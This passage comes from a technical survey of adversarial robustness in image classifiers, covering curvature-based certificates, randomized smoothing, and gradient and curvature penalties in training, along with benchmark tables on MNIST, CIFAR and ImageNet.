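| 4 | 0.195 | 0.0045 | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, the curvature certificate is almost useless at four layers, so it is poorly suited to auditing ordinary deep networks. It works well on networks trained with the penalty, and the small penalty in this table reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius above a chosen value. Singla and Feizi measured it at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, which is about 14 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel when spread evenly over a digit image. They trained softplus networks with the curvature penalty on perturbed digits and compared them with networks trained by two methods based on interval bounds, which pass ranges of values through the layers. The table shows the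 better of the two interval results for each network depth.

| Layers | Accuracy, curvature | Certified, curvature | Accuracy, interval | Certified, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

The curvature method is ahead at every depth, though its lead shrinks from 25 points to under 9. By default, the paper's certificates cover only the runner-up class. A full guarantee must cover every other class, and one of them can have a smaller radius than the runner-up, so the certified figures may be somewhat too high.

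### Results on photographs

Entesari and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on their own curvature bound. They compared these networks with CRM, which trains for large margins relative to a Lipschitz bound, and with SLL, whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by design. The certified radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Network and method | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
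|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected layers, CRM | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Same, curvature | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Convolutional, CRM | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Same, curvature | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL with curvature | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The gains are substantial, but each row is a different network, so part of the gains may come from the training rather than the certificate. The certified changes are also tiny. An ℓ2 change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each value by less than one brightness level. With ordinary training, the convolutional network reached 79.95% accuracy but had no certified images at any of these radii.

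The same constants can also prove that an adversarial example exists. A step in the steepest downward direction lowers the margin by at least gr − Mr²/2, so the margin must reach zero by

r = (g − √(g² − 2Mm))/M

provided that 2Mm is at most g². With m = g = 1 and M = 0.25, the nearest adversarial example is between 0.90 and 1.17 away. With M = 1 the proviso fails, and we get only the lower limit of 0.732.

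For one six-layer network with 56.19% accuracy, this calculation proved that 645 of the 10,000 test images had adversarial examples within 36/255. The network's certified accuracy at that radius was 47.16%, so its true robust accuracy was between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary PGD attack reduced accuracy to 48.46%, which lowered the upper bound to that value.

### Second-order CLEVER

For larger networks, Weng and colleagues estimate M by sampling. They compute the Hessian's spectral norm at random points in the ball, using repeated Hessian-vector products, and fit the same extreme-value distribution as in first-order CLEVER. Like the original score, the result is an estimate, not a bound.

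They compared the two versions on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10, with 20,000 samples per estimate. The table gives average ℓ2 scores and the average size of the perturbations an attack found.

| Rival class | First-order | Second-order | Images with a higher second-order score | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
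| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

The second-order score was better on average only for the runner-up class, which by definition has the smallest margin. This fits the condition M ≤ 2L(L − g)/m, which is easier to meet when the margin m is small. The condition does not explain why the score did worse for the random class than for the least likely class.

### Adding the Hessian at the input

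HiTaB, the 2026 successor by Entesari and Fazlyab, uses the third-order bound from the section on the Taylor remainder, with the exact Hessian at x and a limit K on how fast the Hessian changes. The paper gives the first practical method for bounding K in a deep network, using a composition rule like the one for M. The Hessian adds to the bound only where it bends the function in the harmful direction.

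They tested it on a small tanh network that steers a simulated quadrotor around two obstacles, aiming to bound every position the quadrotor could reach within one second. The algorithm splits the set of possible states into smaller boxes until the bounds are within a chosen tolerance, so it needs fewer boxes when the bounds are tighter.

| Tolerance | Method | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient and M | 908,000 | 320 |
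| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 | 109 |
| 0.001 | Gradient and M | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 | 531 |

At the finer tolerance, HiTaB needed 73% fewer boxes but saved almost no time, because each box took about 3.5 times as long. For a box-shaped region, the method multiplies the largest curvature by the number of inputs. The controller has only six inputs, so this is a much smaller handicap than it would be for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

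### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a curvature bound for any classifier, including a ReLU network or one that rounds its inputs. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. Let f(x) be 1 if the network chooses that class for x and 0 otherwise. The smoothed classifier's output is p(x), the average of f(x + noise).

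This average is smooth even where f jumps. Moving x only moves the bell curve that weights the values of f, and the bell curve is itself smooth. In a direction u of length 1, the second derivative of p is the average of

f(x + noise) · ((u·noise)²/σ² − 1)/σ²

Since f is always between 0 and 1, the second derivative of p along u is largest when f is 1 where the noise along u exceeds σ in size and 0 elsewhere. This maximum is about 0.48/σ², so M = 0.48/σ² is valid for every network. The slope of p is at most 0.40/σ for a similar reason.

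Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is the largest radius that p alone can guarantee. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the largest radius that p and its gradient norm can guarantee together. For σ = 1 and p = 0.8, its formula gives the following radii.

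| Gradient norm of p | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.28, the largest possible | 0.84 |
| 0.14 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.27 |

The radius without the gradient is 0.84. Halving the gradient from its maximum increases the radius by only about 20%, and even a zero gradient increases it by only 51%. At p = 0.99, the gain from a zero gradient falls to about 11%. The gain is limited because the gradient can be zero even when the network's errors lie in two regions on opposite sides of x, since their effects on the gradient cancel. An attacker can then move towards one of these regions, which contains half of all the errors.

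Levine and colleagues proved that such a worst case exists for every possible pair of p and gradient norm, so no stronger certificate can be proved from these two numbers alone. Estimating the gradient norm also takes many noisy samples, and with their method the number needed grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions. On digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, they saw no significant gain until they used 10 million samples per image.

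Their alternative, dipole smoothing, tests the network at x + noise and x − noise together. If the network is wrong at both points, the errors lie in opposite directions from x, so they cannot both help the same attack. The required number of samples does not depend explicitly on the number of inputs. Dipole smoothing gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, particularly with a million samples.

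Gradient information has helped more in regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, bound the change in a smoothed prediction using its gradient norm G and the variance V of the network's outputs under noise. Within an ℓ2 distance r, the change is at most

Gr + √(V − σ²G²) · √(e^(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²)

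For small r, the second term is proportional to r², so the bound is again a gradient term plus a curvature term. Without G, the bound grows linearly in r at the steepest rate that the variance allows.

They tested versions of both bounds that also use the known range of the output. On a network that predicts how far a digit has been rotated, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, using the gradient raised the average certified radius from 0.090 to 0.210. An earlier method, α-smoothing, reached 0.120. Each method used its own best noise level, which was 0.75 with the gradient and 0.06 for both the bound without it and α-smoothing. On a network that estimates age from photographs, the best noise level was 0.75 with or without the gradient, and the gain was proportionally smaller, from 1.651 to 2.152.

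These radii are not strict guarantees, because the confidence intervals for G and V become exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. In a check on 100 digits, an attack succeeded inside the certified radius for two of them, once at 39% of that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error, and two failures are within the rate their confidence level allows.

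## Training networks to have small input gradients and what the experiments show

Certified training, covered in the previous section, penalises a bound that holds throughout a ball around each training image. Penalising the gradient only at the image itself takes less computation. It has made large image classifiers much harder to attack, but it does not limit the gradient anywhere else in the ball.

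### The gradient penalty

To make a classifier robust, we would like to choose weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of the worst loss in each image's perturbation ball. Finding the worst loss exactly is too hard, so the gradient penalty replaces it with a first-order estimate:

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖

Here ℓ is the loss, ε is the radius of the ball, and the norm is the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ ball. For the toy classifier from the first section, the loss at (1, 1) is 0.127 and its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 0.358. With ε = 0.1, the estimate is 0.163, and the true worst loss in the ball is 0.166.

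In practice, researchers multiply the second term by an adjustable factor. A larger factor usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

Finlay and Oberman penalise the squared norm instead. They imagine an attacker who can choose a perturbation δ of any size, but whose gain is reduced by ‖δ‖²/(2c). If the gradient has dual norm g, the best step of length r has a net gain of gr − r²/(2c) to first order. This is largest at r = cg, where it equals cg²/2. The squared penalty puts more weight than the plain norm on the images with the largest gradients.

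### Double backpropagation and the finite-difference shortcut

Training adjusts each weight using the derivative of the objective with respect to that weight. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, so we have to differentiate twice. Double backpropagation does this by first computing the input gradient and then running backpropagation through that computation. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

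Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation. They compute the input gradient, scale it to length 1 to get a direction d, and treat d as fixed. For a small step h, the gradient's ℓ2 norm is then approximately

(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h

This shortcut depends only on two values of the loss, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it with respect to the weights. It was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. Training an ImageNet network on four graphics cards took 34 hours with the penalty and 20 hours without it.

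The finite-difference shortcut also penalises part of the Taylor remainder. For the function 0.1u + 2u² at u = 0, a step of h = 0.01 gives a slope of 0.12, although the gradient is 0.1. The extra 0.02 comes from the curvature. The penalty includes the remainder only at distance h, and h may be much smaller than the attack radius.

### The gap between the penalty and the guarantee

The mean-value inequality uses the largest gradient norm in a ball around the input, which is usually a new image, but the penalty lowers the average gradient norm at the training images. A network can therefore have a small penalty and still be fragile, because its gradients may be large at a few training images, at new images, or a short distance from any image.

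Gradients at new images can be much larger than at training images. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that average gradient norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, even for networks trained with a gradient penalty.

A small gradient at an image is also weak evidence of how the network behaves in the rest of the ball. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) left 0.25% of them correctly classified. On those 25 or so photographs, the loss gradient had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.03, compared with 3,021 where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, still reduced the network's accuracy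 to zero, so the tiny gradients had stopped PGD without making the network robust.

Some recent work still infers robustness from the first-order term alone. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains networks so that the loss gradient is parallel to the input vector, and concludes that they are robust to perturbations at right angles to the input because these have no first-order effect on the loss. This does not follow, because higher-order effects can still be large. For example, the function x₁ + 100x₂² has gradient (1, 0) at the point (1, 0), parallel to the input, but a perturbation of (0, 0.1) doubles its value from 1 to 2.

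Since the penalty itself proves nothing about the ball, the case for it has to come from attacks on trained networks.

### First- and second-order penalties on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training is the usual baseline. At each update, an attack such as PGD searches the ball for a perturbation with a high loss, and the network then learns to classify the perturbed image correctly. This tests points away from the original image, but an attack with K steps makes training take roughly K times as much computation.

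In their SOAR study, Ma and colleagues compared adversarial training with first- and second-order penalties. They trained small residual networks (ResNet-10) on CIFAR-10 to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The first-order penalty was ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient.

The second-order penalty limits the largest value of the second-order expansion in the ball. Its derivation encloses the ℓ∞ ball in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of inputs, and combines the gradient and the Hessian in one matrix with d + 1 rows and columns. The penalty is (dε² + 1)/2 times the length of that matrix's product with a random vector. For CIFAR-10 at this ε, (dε² + 1)/2 is about 2.

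Penalising derivatives at the image itself led to gradient masking in this study, so Ma and colleagues computed both penalties at a perturbed image inside the ball. The table gives accuracy at 8/255.

| Training | No attack | 20-step PGD | Targeted attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.6% | 42.9% | 39.0% | 47.8% |
| First-order penalty | 65.8% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% |
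| Second-order penalty | 88.0% | 56.1% | 18.3% | 35.9% |

PGD and the targeted attack both follow gradients, but PGD increases the cross-entropy loss, while the targeted attack uses differences between class scores and aims for particular wrong classes. Square Attack uses no gradients. The targeted attack and Square Attack are both part of AutoAttack.

Under PGD alone, the second-order penalty looks far better than adversarial training. Under the targeted attack, it does worse than even the first-order penalty. Ma and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

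- The network may have overfitted to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss.
- It may rely partly on gradient masking, so that PGD misses adversarial examples that exist.
- The second-order expansion may be too inaccurate at this radius.

The Square Attack results support the second explanation, because this gradient-free attack reduced accuracy to 35.9%, while PGD reduced it only to 56.1%. Masking cannot account for all of the apparent robustness, because accuracy would then have fallen to about zero. The study also shows that a single check can easily miss masking, since SimBA, another gradient-free attack, left accuracy at 68.6%, the highest of any attack tested.

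Results under the targeted attack also support the third explanation. At 4/255, the second-order penalty gave 52.6% accuracy and the first-order penalty gave 46.9%. At 6/255, the second-order penalty did worse, with 33.2% against 36.9%. It therefore helped only at the smallest radius, where an expansion should be most accurate.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Until 2024, gradient penalties had not competed with adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then came close with a plain first-order penalty, computed only on unaltered photographs. They used the base-size version of Swin, a vision transformer, and started from a network that already classified ImageNet well. Their objective was

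0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The number σ = 0.225 accounts for a rescaling of the pixel values before they enter the network. Double backpropagation supplied the derivatives. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on three-step PGD attacks at 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
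| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and at 1/255 the two were nearly equal. Each training batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, about 63% of the 2.94 seconds adversarial training took. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy without an attack by about 1.5 points.

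Several checks suggest that this result is not due to gradient masking. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised the success rate by only 0.02%. The penalised network had 63.6% accuracy on perturbations made for the adversarially trained network, but 54% when the same attack used the penalised network's own gradients, so those gradients were useful to an attacker. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew.

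The penalty did well on CIFAR-10 too. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalised network had 39.6% accuracy, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. Without an attack, the penalised network had 77.7% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for adversarial training.

### Why smooth activations matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues investigated why earlier attempts had failed by changing only the activation function in one trained ResNet-50. They replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. They then trained each network for three epochs (passes through the training images) to recover its accuracy, and for another 50 with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

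| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty, but only one with adversarial training.

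A single ReLU unit, max(0, wx + b), shows the difficulty. At x = 0, its slope is w if b is positive and 0 if b is negative. The slope jumps as b crosses zero but is otherwise constant in b, so its derivative with respect to b is zero wherever it exists. Double backpropagation therefore provides no gradient for lowering b, even though lowering it far enough would remove the slope. With a softplus unit, a smooth version of ReLU, the slope changes gradually with b, so gradient descent can reduce the slope by lowering b.

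ReLU networks can benefit from some gradient penalties. Finlay and Oberman used ReLUs throughout and reduced their CIFAR-10 network's error rate at 2/255 from 70.8% to 18.5%. Their finite-difference step can detect a crease between x and x + hd, which may have helped. They also used a different penalty and much easier images, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which difference was responsible.

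Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse even in smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. They suggest this as another reason for the earlier failures.

### Whether the remainder explains the gap

The penalised Swin network trails adversarial training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. We would expect the gap to widen with the radius if the penalty controls the first-order term but not the remainder, which grows faster with distance.

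These three numbers are weak evidence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that they trained the rival network at 4/255. Adversarial training at 1/255 might have done better at that radius, so the near parity there may be misleading. The gap also doesn't grow quadratically with the radius, as a second-order remainder would. Measured from each network's accuracy without an attack, the penalised network loses 1.0, 1.8 and 5.1 points more than its rival at the three radii. The gap grows about fivefold as the radius grows fourfold, whereas a quadratic term would grow sixteenfold. But accuracy counts images that cross a threshold, so the gap need not grow in proportion to the remainder.

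An older experiment partly addresses the objection about the training radius. Finlay and Oberman trained separate CIFAR-10 networks on attacks of 2/255 and 8/255, and compared both with one network trained with a gradient penalty. The penalised network had a higher error rate than the network trained at the radius being tested, by 1.7 percentage points at 2/255 and 12.7 at 8/255. (The paper's text puts the gap at about 5 points, but at 8/255 that is true only against the network trained at 2/255.) The gap therefore widened even when the comparison network was trained at the test radius, although a stronger penalty might have narrowed it at 8/255.

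Direct measurements on the Swin networks are more informative. At unaltered photographs, the penalised and adversarially trained networks both have an average ℓ2 gradient norm of 0.31, and their Hessians have average spectral norms of 0.79 and 0.75 respectively. For an ordinary Swin network, the average gradient norm is 28.7 and the average Hessian norm is about a million. The two robust networks differ more along the path from the original photograph to an attacked image, where the penalised network's gradient and curvature rise faster. Its loss starts lower than the adversarially trained network's but soon becomes higher.

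By these measurements, the attack also goes beyond the range where a first-order estimate is reliable. The ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm averages about 2.2 in both networks. Using the Hessian at the photograph as the curvature bound gives a crossover radius of 2/2.2, or about 0.9 in ℓ2 length. A change of 4/255 to all 150,528 inputs has an ℓ2 length of 6.1, or 27 after rescaling the pixel values. The curvature could therefore matter more than the gradient at the edge of the ball.

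Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured a form of linearity error. They compared the loss at a random point between two perturbed images with the value that a straight line between those images would predict. The average squared error was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 with the gradient penalty and 0.000008 with adversarial training. The networks with lower error were also more robust, but the average over random perturbations may be far below the linearisation error, which is the worst case in the ball.

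A final experiment applied the gradient penalty at attacked images instead of unaltered ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 56.5%, slightly higher than with adversarial training. This network started as the adversarially trained one and was trained for only one more epoch, so the result shows that the penalty can add a little to adversarial training, but not that it can replace such training.

### Penalising curvature

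If the remainder is the problem, we can penalise it directly. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, first examines what adversarial training does to the loss. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network further on attacked images. The Hessian's largest eigenvalues fell sharply, so the loss became closer to linear around each image.

This change also made simple attacks more effective relative to complex ones. Against the original network at 4/255, the fast gradient sign method left 38.0% accuracy and 20-step PGD left 0.2%. After the extra training, the two attacks left 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, one gradient step finds most of the adversarial examples that twenty steps can find.

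Their own method, CURE, tries to produce the same change without attacking the network. It penalises

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the gradient's signs. They chose this direction because the curvature is usually high there. The finite step h lets the penalty detect nearby creases in a ReLU network.

Under 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network had 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. The larger CURE network had 44.5% accuracy under a gradient-free attack, which was therefore weaker than PGD, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Controlling curvature along one direction at one distance thus recovered most of the benefit of adversarial training.

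Srinivas and colleagues separate the effects of gradient and curvature more cleanly. They define normalised curvature as the Hessian's spectral norm divided by the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so shrinking a network's gradients is not enough to lower it.

Their method limits the curvature of the layers instead of measuring the Hessian at each image. It replaces ReLU with a version of softplus that the network can adjust from nearly linear to nearly as sharp as ReLU, and it penalises sharpness. It also prevents the linear layers from stretching their inputs and penalises stretching in the normalisation layers.

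The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The last three columns give accuracy under PGD attacks in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 60.0% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 61.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 71.9% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
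| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 72.7% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 72.8% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The curvature penalty alone does little because the gradient remains large. Adding it to the gradient penalty raises accuracy by 0.8 points at the smallest radius, 2.3 at the next and 4.6 at the largest, even though the average gradient norm rises slightly. The size of the gradient at the image therefore can't explain the improvement, which grows with the radius, as expected under the remainder account.

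The adversarially trained network is still the most robust at the two larger radii, even though its normalised curvature is more than twice that of the network trained with both penalties. The Hessian at the image evidently does not fully measure the remainder either. These attacks are also very small, since an ℓ2 length of 0.2 spread evenly over a CIFAR-100 image changes each value by less than one brightness level.

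Low curvature also keeps the gradient stable, which matters when people use gradients to explain a network's decisions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compared several training methods for this purpose, including curvature penalties, and found adversarial training particularly effective on CIFAR-10.

### Penalising the linearisation error

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) penalised γ, the largest error in the linear approximation of the loss around x for any perturbation δ in the ball. The loss at x + δ differs from the loss at x by at most |∇ℓ(x)·δ| + γ. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), runs a few steps of gradient ascent to find the perturbation with the largest error. It then adds two terms to the loss, one for that error and one for the first-order change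 |∇ℓ(x)·δ| at the same perturbation.

In principle, a small γ and a small loss at x are enough to keep the prediction from changing, even without the second term. If the gradient has dual norm g, some perturbation of size ε lowers the first-order estimate of the loss by εg. Since cross-entropy is never negative, the true loss there is at least zero, so εg is at most ℓ(x) + γ. The loss anywhere in the ball is therefore at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. If this is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half throughout the ball and the prediction cannot change. Qin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through a quadratic approximation and found that the second term still helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

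This argument holds even for a saturated classifier, because γ is large if the loss rises sharply nearby. But LLR does not produce a certificate, because gradient ascent finds only a lower bound on γ.

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with softplus activations and tested it on 1,000 images. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR gave 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. This was the best published result in 2019, though well below the transformer results above. LLR needed two ascent steps per update instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware.

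At a radius of 16/255, LLR and adversarial training both gave about 6% accuracy under attack, but LLR had lower accuracy without an attack (51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training). Qin and colleagues suspect that this radius is too large to be a reasonable test, since some attacked images visibly contained parts of objects from other classes.

They also compared methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, using softplus networks of the same design and an attack that tried every wrong class. LLR, which penalises the worst remainder that a search can find, gave 52.8% accuracy. Adversarial training gave 49.8%, and CURE, which penalises curvature in one chosen direction, gave 45.5%.

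### Catastrophic overfitting

The form of adversarial training that needs the least computation uses the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step to a corner of the ball. It often works at first, but then accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to zero, sometimes within one epoch, while accuracy under the single-step attack keeps rising. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

A single-step attack finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear. Suppose the loss rises from 0.1 at the image to 5 halfway to the corner, then falls back to 0.1 at the corner. The attack tests only the corner, so the image appears safe during training. The network in the discussion of gradient masking, which was trained on single-step attacks, failed in this way.

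Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked the first-order remainder for single-step attacks during training on CIFAR-10. The remainder jumped when accuracy under 20-step PGD collapsed. With TRADES, which uses multi-step attacks, the remainder stayed negligible throughout training. The network trained on single-step attacks ended with 78.4% accuracy under the attack used in training and 0% under 50-step PGD.

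Qin and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they varied the number of attack steps. With one or two steps per update, the linearisation error was around 10 and accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. With four steps, the error was around 0.1 and accuracy was 45.9%. Sixteen steps raised accuracy only to 46.1%.

The two changes could share a cause, but experiments that penalise the linearisation error suggest that the error itself matters. When Qin and colleagues trained a network with such a penalty, using two ascent steps, it reached 44.5%, whereas adversarial training with two steps gave 0%. Li and Yu added a similar penalty to single-step training and avoided the collapse. Their network kept 49.6% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.0% and 46.4% for TRADES, and an epoch took 1.5 minutes instead of 13.2. Another remedy, starting the single step from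 a random point, kept 45.1% accuracy under the same PGD attack.

However, random starts do not always prevent the collapse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network on single-step attacks with random starts, and it still began to fail after 43 epochs. By epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under the single-step attack and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse in the same 100-epoch schedule. Both methods use only a single gradient at the image, but the penalty makes that gradient small, while single-step training only lowers the loss at the point reached by following the gradient.

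### ImageNet robustness in 2026

Adversarial training is still the standard method. *VanillaBench*, a comparison published in July 2026, reports that robust ImageNet models keep between 26% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. MeanSparse Swin-L, one of the strongest, reaches 62.1% under attack and 78.8% on unaltered images. On unaltered images, the robust models are still 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

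The 51.6% from the gradient penalty is about ten points below MeanSparse Swin-L. Part of this difference comes from network size. Among the adversarially trained models that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured, the large version of Swin was 3.4 points more robust than the base version, which is the size they used for the penalty.

In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested a base-size Swin model from the 2024 study on 1,000 ImageNet images. The model scored 53.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 79.1% without an attack. The paper's table names the study the model came from but not how the model was trained, so these scores don't clearly confirm the earlier result for the penalty.

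Researchers are still looking for substitutes that need less computation. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) penalise a ReLU network's response in a few sensitive directions, which they find from the weights and which units are active, without differentiating with respect to the input. On MNIST, removing these directions from attack perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, compared with 25.4% when they removed the same number of random directions.

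Each update in their training takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. The method matches 40-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length, and three-step training up to 2%. For larger perturbations it does worse than both, which Johnson and Rim attribute to its reliance on the linear piece that contains the original image.
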